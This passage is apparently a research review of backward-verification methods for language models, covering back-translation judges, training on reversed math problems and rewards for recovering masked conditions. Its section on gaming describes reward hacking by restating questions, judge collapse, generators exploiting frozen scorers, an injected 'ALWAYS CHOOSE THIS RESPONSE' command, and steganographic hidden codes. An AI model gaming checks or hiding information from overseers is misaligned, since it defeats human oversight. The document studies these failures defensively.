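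Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own. Results were also less favourable for Clover, the earlier system that supplied the Dafny examples. Clover rebuilt English descriptions from formal specifications and had GPT-4 compare them with the originals. According to Amster and colleagues, it accepted all 60 correct examples but rejected only 40% to 70% of incorrect ones, depending on the type.

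Yu and colleagues tested back-translation on Lean statements that models had written for Chinese university entrance exam problems. Back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a direct judge. F1 penalises both false acceptances and false rejections, so it doesn't show which error was more common. Their method, LeanScorer, reached 0.92 by splitting each problem into premises and conclusions and judging each translation separately, much as RCoT compares conditions.

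The judge can also check whether each text implies the other, which is more exact than asking whether they mean the same. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), it first decides whether the back-translation implies the original statement and whether the original implies the back-translation. The first implication matters more because it means that proving the back-translated statement also proves the original. For example, a proof for all real numbers is enough if the original was only about positive numbers, but a proof for positive numbers would not establish a theorem about all real numbers.

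*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) requires a statement to pass both back-translation and direct inspection, and adds a numerical check and a check for vacuous proofs. Requiring both judgements should reduce false acceptances but also lead to more rejections of faithful statements.

### Letting a program make the comparison

The clearest evidence for having a program make the comparison comes from code summaries. In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had a model rebuild functions from their summaries, ran the original and rebuilt versions on automatically generated inputs, and measured how often the outputs matched. They tested this score on 84 pairs of summaries where they had independently agreed which was more correct. The more correct summary scored higher in 96% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which rated the summaries by reading them alongside the code, rated it higher in only 51%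 and 60%, although both are stronger than the model that rebuilt the functions. Part of the gap may come from ties, since a judge that rated both summaries equally had not picked the better one.

However, the program has to measure the right thing. When Allamanis and colleagues had models describe code edits and then reproduce them, Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of the edits exactly and Gemini Nano 2 only 5.2%. Their word-overlap scores were almost equal, at 73.7 and 72.3, because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged.

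Exact matching is too strict for most programs, since different code can do the same job, but it suits tasks with a single right result. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, had models work through compression algorithms that should restore the original text exactly. The models often succeeded in each direction separately but failed the full round trip. So an exact comparison removes the judge's errors, but the model can still make mistakes in the backward step.

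Lean can compare two formal statements by trying to prove each from the other. *ITPEval* (2026) uses this test to check translations into Lean. If both proofs succeed, the statements are equivalent, but a failure may only mean that the search missed a proof. The test also requires a trusted Lean version of the statement, which is usually unavailable.

The method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) needs no trusted version. Amster and colleagues describe a system that translates a law into formal logic, then back into English, and then into formal logic again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions agree. But if the first translation leaves out an exception in the law, the English version may leave it out too, and the two formal versions will then agree. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) likewise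 warns that round trips in general show internal consistency but can preserve an error that both directions share.

The check is therefore strongest when a program can compare the rebuilt question with the original, as it can for a summary of code. For a new program or theorem, the question is usually in English and a model has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, which is where the check is weakest.

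## What happens when models are trained on backward reasoning?

A backward check requires extra computation for every question. When a model is trained on backward reasoning, the developer does the extra computation during training, before anyone uses the model. Afterwards, the model usually answers questions in the ordinary forward direction, without a check.

Developers have trained models on backward reasoning in three ways. The simplest is to add reversed problems to the training set, so that a model practises finding how many apples Jack has from the total, as well as finding the total. Another is to train the model to write the reversed problem itself. Both methods need problems with known answers. The third uses a backward check as a reward, which makes the model more likely to give answers that lead back to the question. This works even when nobody knows the right answer.

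### Reversed problems as extra data

Self-Verification and FOBAR create reversed problems to test answers. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the same two formats to create training examples. In one problem, James buys five packs of beef that weigh four pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, and pays $110. Replacing the five with x and stating the $110 total gives a new problem whose answer is five. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated solutions to the new problems, and the researchers kept only those that recovered the hidden number. Of the 395,000 training examples, 110,000 were reversed problems. The others were additional solutions to the original questions or to reworded versions of them.

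They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, training the existing model further on these examples. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K after training on the examples made from GSM8K.

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 7,473 | 41.6% |
| Additional solutions | 80,000 | 59.6% |
| Additional solutions and reworded questions | 160,000 | 60.6% |
| All of these and reversed problems | 240,000 | 64.4% |

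Additional solutions to the original questions produced most of the improvement. Adding reversed problems came with a further gain of 3.8 points, but it also made the training set 50% larger, so part of that gain could come from size. To control for size, Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they started with 80,000 additional solutions and added 20,000 examples of one kind at a time. More solutions raised accuracy by 0.1 points and reworded questions by 0.4. Reversed problems raised it by 2.3 points in FOBAR's format and 2.6 in Self-Verification's, or about 30 to 34 more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions.

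They attribute the difference to variety. The more the new examples differed from the existing ones, measured by the distance between their embeddings, the more accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.97. But they compared only four kinds of data. If they are right, reversed problems help because they are unfamiliar rather than because they run backward, and equally unfamiliar forward problems might have helped just as much.

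*MathGenie* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues) creates new problems by altering a known solution and having a specially trained model write the question that the altered solution would answer. It then generates a new solution that combines text with code.

Zhao and colleagues used their ReverseMath problems for reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, ordinary code compares its final answers with the known one, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored above average. Reversed problems suit this training because the hidden number is the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Each reversed problem requires an original problem with a known answer, so the method can only expand an existing set of labelled problems.

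They took 1,000 GSM8K problems and added one reversed version of each. For comparison, they trained the same models on two copies of the 1,000 originals, so the training sets were the same size. The table averages their results over four models with three to eight billion parameters. MGSM contains grade-school math problems in several languages.

| | Before training | Originals twice | Originals and reversed |
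|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.3% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| MGSM | 30.5% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| AgentCoMa | 16.4% | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Training on reversed problems produced higher scores than training on duplicates in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, based on the scores in the paper, although the count stated in its text is 17. The average advantage was 0.9 points. The average gain over no training was smaller, at 0.7 points, because training on duplicates made the models slightly worse.

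Zhao and colleagues emphasise the gains on harder benchmarks, since the training problems were all grade-school arithmetic. Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. One Llama model doubled its AIME 2024 score from 1.8% to 3.6%, or five more correct answers in 280 attempts. Duplicates are also a weak baseline, because a model learns little from seeing the same problem again. The GSM8K training set has more than 6,000 other problems, and adding 1,000 of those instead of duplicates would have shown whether reversing a problem helps more than adding a new one.

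### Learning to write the reversed problem

Chen and colleagues designed RevThink to teach a model backward checking during training, instead of running the check later. A large teacher model prepares examples for a smaller student. The teacher was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the students were seven-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Gemma.

For each question Q with a known answer, the teacher writes a chain of thought R_f, a reversed question Q_b, and a second chain of thought R_b that solves the reversed question. Chen and colleagues keep the example only if R_f ends in the right answer and the teacher judges R_b to be consistent with the original question. The student then learns three tasks together. For n examples, the training loss is

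L = (1 ÷ 3n) × Σ [ℓ(Q → R_f) + ℓ(Q → Q_b) + ℓ(Q_b → R_b)]

Each ℓ is a cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the teacher's text. The three terms train the student to solve the question, write the reversed question, and solve the reversed question. After training, the student receives only Q and writes only a forward chain of thought.

The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets, which cover everyday knowledge, mathematics, tables, dates and whether one sentence follows from another.

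| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.6% | 46.8% |
| One forward solution per question | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| Two forward solutions per question | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| RevThink | 63.2% | 61.2% |

The average gain of 13.53 points over no training covers only these eight datasets, although the paper's abstract attributes it to 12. In the other four tests, the student trained on one dataset and answered questions from another. RevThink also beat the best alternative there, by 2.1 to 5.4 points.

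The fairest comparison is with training on two forward solutions per question, because that method also gives the student extra text from the teacher. RevThink beats it by an average of 5.1 points. About half of that lead comes from a single dataset, which is different for each student. Mistral gained 21 points on dates and six on tables, while Gemma gained two on dates and 19 on tables. In mathematics, where backward checks began, the lead was at most 1.8 points, and Gemma did very slightly worse with RevThink on GSM8K.

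Chen and colleagues also trained student models with only parts of the loss. Training only on solving reversed questions gave the worst results and could leave a student worse than before training, probably because the test had no questions of that kind. Training on both forward solutions and writing reversed questions helped, and training on all three tasks worked best. Forward solutions are therefore still the main part of the training, and the backward tasks supplement them.

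They also found that one combined loss worked better than splitting each example into three separate exercises. On StrategyQA, a set of everyday yes-or-no questions, the student model scored 73.4% with the combined loss and 71.2% with the better of two split versions. But the paper's main results give RevThink 71.0% on StrategyQA with the same student, so a two-point difference may be only variation between runs.

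On competition mathematics, RevThink helped most with elementary algebra, precalculus and probability, and made no significant difference in number theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that number theory problems are harder to reverse. For example, 7, 12 and 17 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so the remainder doesn't identify the original number.

*BackMATH* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) combined reversed problems with a model trained to judge individual steps. ChatGPT wrote reversed versions of about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and people reviewed them. The most common fault was that ChatGPT reworded a problem without reversing it. For example, it changed "solve 2x + 3 = 7" into a request for the value of t in 2t + 3 = 7.

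They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to turn problems into reversed ones and then used two reward models for reinforcement learning. A forward reward model scores each step of an ordinary solution, and a backward one, BackPRM, scores the steps of a reversed problem and its solution. In both cases, multiplying the step scores gives the total, so a single bad step can ruin it. The final reward is the average of the two totals:

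reward = (forward score + backward score) ÷ 2

On MATH, accuracy was 15.1% with the forward reward model alone and 21.9% with the backward one added. That is a large difference, but the second model was trained on another 10,000 examples, and Zhang and Xiong did not test a second forward model in its place. Their final system also scored 1.6 points higher than MetaMath on GSM8K, which would be eight of the 500 problems they used for validation. BackPRM is trained to judge written steps, so these results are weak evidence about a reward that compares a recovered value with a hidden one.

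### Rewarding answers that lead back to the question

She, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DuPO*, use that comparison as the reward. Because an answer alone rarely identifies its question, DuPO splits the input x into a known part xₖ and an unknown part xᵤ. The model writes an answer y, then tries to recover the unknown part from y and xₖ. If x̂ᵤ is what it recovers, the reward is

r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ × d(xᵤ, x̂ᵤ))

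Here d measures the difference between the original and the recovered part, and λ determines how sharply the reward falls as that difference grows. In mathematics, the unknown part is a masked number, and the reward depends only on whether the model recovers it exactly. In this case, the method applies FOBAR's backward check to every answer the model writes during training.

One of their problems gives a triangle with a circumscribed circle of radius 13 and an inscribed circle of radius 6, and asks for the product of two sides. The model's candidate answers were 468, 108 and 312. The model then tried to recover each radius from the rest of the problem and one of these answers. It succeeded in 69.1% of attempts with 468, the right answer, and in none with 108 or 312.

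Not every number works this well, so She and colleagues filter the reversed problems first. Code masks suitable numbers in about 319,000 questions, skipping subscripts, exponent bases and similar numbers, to produce about 1.06 million reversed problems. A model then samples up to 32 answers to each original question and tries to recover the hidden number from each. They keep a reversed problem only if exactly one of the distinct answers leads back to the hidden number.

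This rule removes problems whose hidden number is irrelevant, since no answer should lead back to it except by a lucky guess. It also removes problems that give the number away, since every answer will lead back to it. But the rule does not guarantee that the one answer that leads back to the hidden number is right. In the school-trip problem, the wrong answer of 2.75 buses leads back to the hidden number of children, but the right answer of three does not. The rule would keep this problem, and the reward would then teach the model not to round up.

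The filter helped considerably. Training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three competition tests from 35.8% to 43.1% with the filter and to 39.5% without it. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 77.2% to 84.7% with the filter and to 79.3% without it. The next table includes a fourth competition.

| Model | Before DuPO | After DuPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 1.5B | 30.2% | 36.5% |
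| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 7B | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.9% | 74.4% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron, 7B | 77.1% | 84.4% |

All four models improved, by 6.4 points on average. The paper describes the scores as averages over 32 attempts at each problem, but each model's score on every test corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, as a single attempt at each would produce. If the models attempted each problem only once, Qwen3's gain of 6.5 points amounts to eight more solved problems out of 130.

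In the most informative experiment, She et al. trained an untuned Qwen3 model on the same questions, once with DuPO's backward check as the reward and once with an answer key. Accuracy rose at nearly the same rate with both rewards and reached about 35% after 600 training steps. The backward check therefore appears to be almost as useful as knowing the answers on questions that passed the filter. The result doesn't show that the check would be as useful on questions the filter discarded.

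A reward can probably be wrong fairly often and still help. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 7,473 solutions that ended in wrong answers, it scored 43.6% on GSM8K, slightly higher than the 41.6% it reached with the original solutions. Training on solutions with right answers gave 52.2%. They suspect that many steps in the wrong solutions were still sound. Higher accuracy after training is therefore only weak evidence that a check judged individual answers correctly.

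DuPO's second task was translation. The reward is the overlap in wording between the original sentence and a back-translation, measured by BLEU, so the model has to recover the entire sentence. Across 756 pairs of source and target languages, training raised Seed-X, a seven-billion-parameter translation model, from 28.8 to 30.3 on BLEU and from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Human judges rated the trained model about level with GPT-4o. They did not rate Seed-X before DuPO training, so their scores don't show how much DuPO contributed.

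Rewards based on word overlap can penalise a good translation. In one example from She and colleagues, an English sentence about the decline of Greek learning was translated into Chinese and back, giving two versions. One repeated the original almost word for word and scored 82. The other used "understanding" for "knowledge" and "fades" for "declined", and scored 16, although it means nearly the same thing. The researchers take the low score as a sign of a poor translation, but the reward also favours literal translations over free ones. FLIP's reward relies on shared words too.

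She and her colleagues also used their check without any training, to choose among a model's answers. The model attempted the reversed problem eight times for each answer, and they selected the answer with the highest recovery rate. This result is valuable because tests of masked-condition checks on recent reasoning models are otherwise lacking. Averaged over two years of the AIME, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 77.7%, slightly ahead of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (74.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (76.3%). Accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the 2024 problems but only 2.2 points on the 2025 problems. They did not compare this method with a majority vote over the same answers, which might have done as well.

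### Better solving, better checking, or both?

Nearly all these results measure how well a model solves ordinary problems. There is less evidence on whether it gets better at checking answers. To do that, it would have to recover hidden conditions more often from right answers without also recovering them more often from wrong ones.

Training improves a model's ability to recover a hidden number in the question from the right answer. Yu and colleagues found that MetaMath did much better than other models of its size on 1,270 reversed GSM8K problems. In the RevThink experiments, accuracy on another reversed version of GSM8K was 17.4% with no training, 27.5% after training on forward solutions alone, and 32.1% after RevThink training. A student model that recovers the hidden number from only about a third of right answers would still be a poor backward checker, even though it solves about 60%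 of the original problems. RevThink therefore seems to help a model solve problems more than it prepares the model to check its work.

None of these studies reports how often a trained model recovers the hidden number from a wrong answer. Figures from DuPO suggest that this could happen often. At the start of training, an untuned Qwen3 model answered 15.2% of the training questions correctly and had a "backward accuracy" of 52.6%. If the second figure counts recoveries from the model's own answers, at least 37% of its answers were wrong and still earned the reward. If it counts only recoveries from right answers, it doesn't measure recoveries from wrong ones. She and colleagues don't specify which they measured. Forward accuracy later rose to 56.5%, so the reward was good enough to learn from.

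Nikazad and Ramanujan measured solving and checking separately, but their "backward verification" is only a PASS or FAIL verdict, not a backward check. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely. They trained one version on pairs of solutions and another on pairs of verdicts on a given answer, with one right and one wrong in each pair. Both versions used examples made from 2,000 GSM8K problems.

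The counts in the table follow from the percentages that they report.

| | Before training | Trained on solutions | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 83.1% (291 of 350) | 86.6% (303 of 350) | 83.6% (209 of 250) |
| Own errors flagged | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| Right answers rejected | 13.4% (39 of 291) | 10.2% (31 of 303) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

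Training on solutions improved the model's problem solving, while training on verdicts hardly affected it. Nikazad and Ramanujan conclude that verdict training improves the model's calibration as a verifier, because the trained model rejects far fewer correct answers. But it also flags fewer of its own errors, so verdict training seems to have made the model more willing to accept answers in general, not better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

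Training on verdicts made the model's rejections more reliable and its acceptances less reliable. About half of the answers it rejected before training were actually wrong, compared with about two thirds afterward. However, a right answer was 2.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one before training, and only 1.8 times as likely afterward. Fewer false rejections would help a system like ProCo, which discards an answer after one failure, but the untrained model was the better checker for someone who wants to catch errors.

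They suggest that preference training makes models more confident in whatever they write, which would explain why both versions flagged fewer errors. The mix of examples could also contribute, because if most of the answers in the training pairs were right, a model could do well by answering PASS more often. With one model, one dataset and between 41 and 59 errors per version, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A model trained to recover hidden numbers might also behave differently.

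Other work shows that solving and checking can improve together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* uses separate rewards for correct solutions and correct judgements, and reports gains in both. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) also separates the two rewards, in models that answer questions about images. The model writes an answer and then a score for it, and the reward for each task changes only how the model does that task. Without this separation, learning one task could interfere with the other.

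The scoring reward also depends on whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, rather than on whether each verdict is correct. That change raised the AUROC of the model's scores by up to 0.19. A model cannot earn this reward by accepting every answer, the tendency that Nikazad and Ramanujan observed. The method checks answers forward, but a developer could apply the same kind of reward to backward checks by comparing how often the model recovers a hidden condition from right answers and from wrong ones.

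## Can a backward check be gamed?

A wrong answer can pass a backward check by accident, for instance when a model makes the same mistake in both directions. The rate of such accidents, w, describes answers that the model gives without the check influencing them. When a developer uses the check to choose among many responses or to train the model, features that help a response pass become more common, even if they are unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

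Even a rare loophole can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's responses restate the question and always pass, while the others pass 60% of the time. The developer keeps the responses that pass, trains the model to reproduce that mix, and repeats this ten times. Each round multiplies the odds of a restating response by 1 ÷ 0.6, so

odds after ten rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × (1 ÷ 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 1.67

About 63% of responses then restate the question, and when they do, passing the check is no evidence that the answer is right. Testing the check on the original responses would barely have detected this loophole.

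Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested a cruder score than FLIP, their method of inferring the instruction from a response. This score counts the words that the response shares with the instruction, so a response that copies the instruction gets full marks. They used each score to pick the best of up to 16 responses on two benchmarks. Human Interest is a set of requests on 16 subjects, with a quality score for each response, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

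| Responses to choose from | Human Interest, FLIP | Human Interest, shared words | IFEval, FLIP | IFEval, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.99 | 29.99 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 30.21 | 29.43 | 58.1% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 31.05 | 28.98 | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| 16 | 31.51 | 24.71 | 62.5% | 52.3% |

Counting shared words worked slightly better than FLIP on IFEval when there were two responses to choose from, but with 16 it was worse than taking a single response. A test with few responses to choose from would therefore not have revealed the problem.

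### Restating the question

In the problem about Lana's nickels, ChatGPT divided 72 by five instead of eight, and the rebuilt question revealed the mistake. Suppose the solution had begun, "Lana has 72 nickels and makes stacks of eight," but had then divided by five. A model could rebuild the right question from the opening sentence alone, so the wrong answer would pass the check.

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP against this trick. They inserted a GPT-5 mini paraphrase of the instruction into randomly chosen rejected responses. For models that judged responses directly, they inserted a command such as "ALWAYS CHOOSE THIS RESPONSE." FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size.

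That is encouraging, but finishing first doesn't by itself mean that the attack hurt FLIP least, because FLIP started well ahead. Before the attack, its average accuracy with small models was 34.5%, compared with 21.0% for the best direct method. The two attacks also work differently, since one supplies the text that the method is meant to recover and the other relies on the judge following a command. Both used fixed wording, but training can find wording that works better.

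Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether training with FLIP had taught a model to restate its instructions. They compared a seven-billion-parameter model's responses on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, before training and after 400 steps.

| Response contains | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
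| Part of the instruction, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| A paraphrase of the instruction | 34.3% | 35.3% |

Copying became less common and paraphrasing hardly changed. Wang and colleagues explain that the inferring model bases its guess on the whole response, so a restated instruction is only more text to summarise. They also found that responses did not get longer, although added length is another common way to raise a score without improving the answer.

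The run was short, however. At 24 prompts per step, 400 steps cover 9,600 prompts, less than one pass through the 12,000 in the training set. Restating the instruction was also common from the start. If no response is counted in more than one row, 69% of responses restated it in some form before training and 58% did afterward, although Wang and colleagues describe such responses as relatively rare.

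Leaked wording did more harm in an experiment with search agents, models that answer questions by looking things up. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, trained such agents without an answer key. A separate model reads the record of an agent's searches and tries to rebuild the question, and the agent earns more reward the closer the rebuilt question is in meaning to the original. The idea is that a good search gathers everything the question asked about, so the model should be able to identify the question from the record.

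An agent can defeat a backward check by pasting the question into the search box. In one example, an agent was asked which pianist born in 1954 composed *Wenji*. It searched for the whole question and found an article about Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937. The search had failed, but a model could still reconstruct the question by copying it from the query.

An and colleagues removed the agent's final response from the record, because it often repeats the question, and replaced names in the queries with labels such as "[LOC]" for a place. In the *Wenji* example, the rebuilding model then had to find the missing title in the search results, which didn't contain it. The next table shows a seven-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy on seven sets of questions after training with different versions of the record.

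| What the rebuilding model received | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Queries, search results and final response | 56.1% |
| Queries and search results | 54.5% |
| Search results only | 58.4% |
| Queries with names masked, and search results | 60.6% |

Masking the names in the queries raised accuracy by about six points. Removing only the final response did not help, so most of the leak was probably in the queries. Even with the leak, training still beat the best method that used no training, which reached 48.6%. All these runs lasted 300 steps, and the agents might have exploited the leak more in a longer run.

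The simplest remedy is to show the checker only the final answer, as masked-condition checks such as FOBAR and DuPO already do. A bare number can't contain a restated question. But this also removes information, and nobody can rebuild the question about Emma and Jack from "five." An essay has no short final answer to show. Masking names is a compromise, but it leaves the question's other words in place, so it gives much less protection when the question has no names.

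A backward check that hides the response can also leave the answer untested. An and colleagues base the reward only on the searches and their results, so an agent that finds the right pages but misreads them can still get the full reward.

### Remembering the question

A checker may also recover a question because it has seen that question before. The bat-and-ball puzzle is so well known that a model could fill in the hidden total of $1.10 from memory, even if the candidate answer were ten cents, which implies a total of $1.20.

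*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same effect. It trains a model to reconstruct the ending of a text and treats success as a sign that the text was in the model's original training data. A backward check on a public benchmark could accidentally measure whether the questions were in the model's training data.

One remedy is to change the numbers in familiar problems. If a bat and ball cost $1.30 together and the bat costs $1.06 more than the ball, the ball costs 12 cents, and the tempting wrong answer is 24 cents. A checker given 24 cents, with the total hidden, should get $1.54 instead of $1.30. It can't rely on the $1.10 total from the well-known version of the problem, which is also wrong here. Another precaution is to give the checker a deliberately wrong answer. If it still recovers the hidden number, the recovery doesn't depend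 on the answer.

In training, memory may do less harm than restating does. Methods such as the one An and colleagues used compare each response with others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If the checker has memorized the question and passes every response, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The danger is greater if only some responses lead the checker to recall the question, for example by mentioning a distinctive name, because training will then favour those responses.

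### Sharing a mistake

In the discounted shirt problem, a model with a misconception could pass its own backward check with the wrong answer, $48. If the same model starts from the right answer, $50, it calculates what price, increased by 20%, comes to $50 and gets $41.67 instead of $40, so the right answer fails. Training on this check would reward the wrong answer and could make the mistake permanent.

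The usual remedy is a separate checker that training doesn't change. DuPO (She et al.) is instead designed for one model to both solve the problem and recover the hidden number. Even so, its accuracy almost kept pace with training on an answer key over 600 steps. A model that was learning to pass the check with wrong answers should have fallen behind, so there was no sign of serious gaming on the filtered questions. No one appears to have tested such a reward over much longer training or deliberately looked for ways to exploit it.

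Experiments with other rewards that models generate for themselves give some idea of what could happen if a backward check were used as a reward. They are only analogies, because none of them required a model to recover any part of the question.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a language model write responses and judge them against a checklist. A response that meets two of a prompt's three requirements, for instance, earns two thirds of the reward. When training changed the writer and the judge together, the judge started to approve almost everything. The model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself went up. They call this "always-yes collapse". To prevent it, they also train the judge on labelled examples and penalise it for approving responses too freely. Another precaution is to separate the rewards for answering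 and judging, as *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* does.

A backward checker cannot just approve an answer, because it has to produce the hidden number. But it could still become permissive by getting better at guessing the number from the rest of the question, regardless of the answer. It would then recover the number more often for wrong answers as well as right ones.

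Freezing the checker helps, but it may not be enough. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied a system that creates images and scores how well they match the prompt. They trained one version in which the scorer changed along with the generator and another with the scorer frozen. GenEval and DPG-Bench are independent tests of how well images match their prompts.

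| | Frozen scorer | Shared scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Scorer's AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images | 0.812 throughout | 0.812 → 0.630 |

The shared scorer got worse at telling good images from bad ones. The frozen scorer did not change, but the generator still learned to exploit its weaknesses. The images looked normal and remained varied but strayed from their prompts; for example, a white truck became a van.

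The frozen scorer also became less useful as the generator changed. The correlation between its scores and those of outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining it on its own judgements helped only briefly, and less each time.

Before training, the frozen scorer and the generator were part of the same network, so they probably started with similar blind spots. A checker from another model family would be more independent, though the generator might still learn to exploit its weaknesses. Chen and Pan got better results by freezing the scorer after a short warm-up and having outside models score one image in 16. A developer using a backward check could include some problems with known answers and track whether wrong answers start to pass more often.

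A reward that is often wrong doesn't always lead to bad training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared two rewards for mathematical answers, one for matching an answer key and the other for matching the most common answer in 16 attempts. Each training step combines the changes suggested by hundreds of problems into a single adjustment of the model. On all five models tested, the two rewards led to adjustments in the same direction, within the margin of error.

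Their explanation is that wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while right votes push it in a common direction. Suppose a share ε of the problems have a wrong majority answer. In a very large batch, the remaining push in a wrong direction, relative to the size of the correct push, is

R = ε × (sₑ ÷ s₀) × √(ρₑ ÷ ρ₀)

The typical sizes of the error and of the correct push on a single problem are sₑ and s₀. The alignment ρₑ measures how far the errors point the same way across problems, and ρ₀ measures this for the correct pushes. If the errors share no common direction, ρₑ is zero and so is R, however many votes are wrong.

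Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the rewards from the answer key. They measured the result as a cosine, which is 1 if the adjustment points in the right direction and negative if it points away.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By a rule based on response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values just above 1 are estimation error. Random mistakes did not change the direction, but the same number of mistakes that shared a pattern could reverse it.

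If backward checks behave the same way, accidental recoveries should do little harm in training, which may help explain why DuPO worked nearly as well as an answer key. A misconception about discounts is more dangerous because the check rewards the same mistake on every discount problem. Restating the question would be even worse if it raised the reward on every problem.

Training on votes has limits too. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, 20 steps of this training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with the answer key raised it to 84.5%. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, trained for longer, with two passes through about 14,000 problems. Training a small Llama model on votes raised its average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 27.3% to 27.8%, compared with 31.5% when they used an answer key. The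 model trained on votes also got worse on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.8%. Du and colleagues argue that popular wrong answers can become dominant late in training. A short test of a backward check could miss a similar decline.

### Hiding information in the answer

The best-known case of a gamed reconstruction test involves images. CycleGAN is a system with two neural networks that train together. In one application, the first network turns an aerial photograph into a map, and the second turns the map back into a photograph. If x is the photograph, F the first network and G the second, training tries to reduce the difference between the original and the rebuilt photograph:

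loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖

A corresponding loss applies to maps converted to photographs and back, and two other networks check that the images look realistic. These constraints are meant to force F to draw accurate maps.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the rebuilt photographs contained details that were not visible in the maps. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed a plain gray area there, but the dots reappeared in the rebuilt photograph. The first network had encoded them in the map as a signal too faint to see, a practice known as steganography.

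Chu and colleagues confirmed this by damaging the map slightly. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. Noise smoothed across neighbouring pixels had little effect. The second network was therefore relying mainly on fine detail rather than the visible map.

Nobody had programmed the networks to do this. Many different photographs fit the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A map with no hidden information therefore cannot lead back to the exact photograph, so training favours any way of hiding the missing details in the map. Chu and colleagues could make the second network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter during training, as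 the second network adapted too.

Backward checks on word problems can create the same incentive. In the school-trip problem, a checker can recover the 110 children from the wrong answer, 2.75 buses, because that answer keeps information that is lost in rounding up to the right answer, three. A reward for recovering the 110 would favour 2.75, just as CycleGAN's loss favoured maps with hidden dots.

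Models could also develop a private code within ordinary text. Suppose one model describes programs, another rebuilds them from the descriptions, and the two are trained together. They could come to use "adds the numbers" for addition and "sums the numbers" for multiplication. The second model would rebuild every program correctly, but a human reader would think the multiplication programs did addition.

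Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a system with a similar structure. One language model describes the internal state of another model in English, and a third model tries to rebuild that state, which is a long list of numbers, from the description. Reinforcement learning trains the describing and rebuilding models together. They checked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning, and the rebuilding still worked. They acknowledge that this result might change under stronger pressure from training.

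Even without a code, successful rebuilding doesn't show that a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an internal state described as a model's belief that it is being tested. The state might instead reflect the artificial wording of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, and the evidence for the description would look the same.

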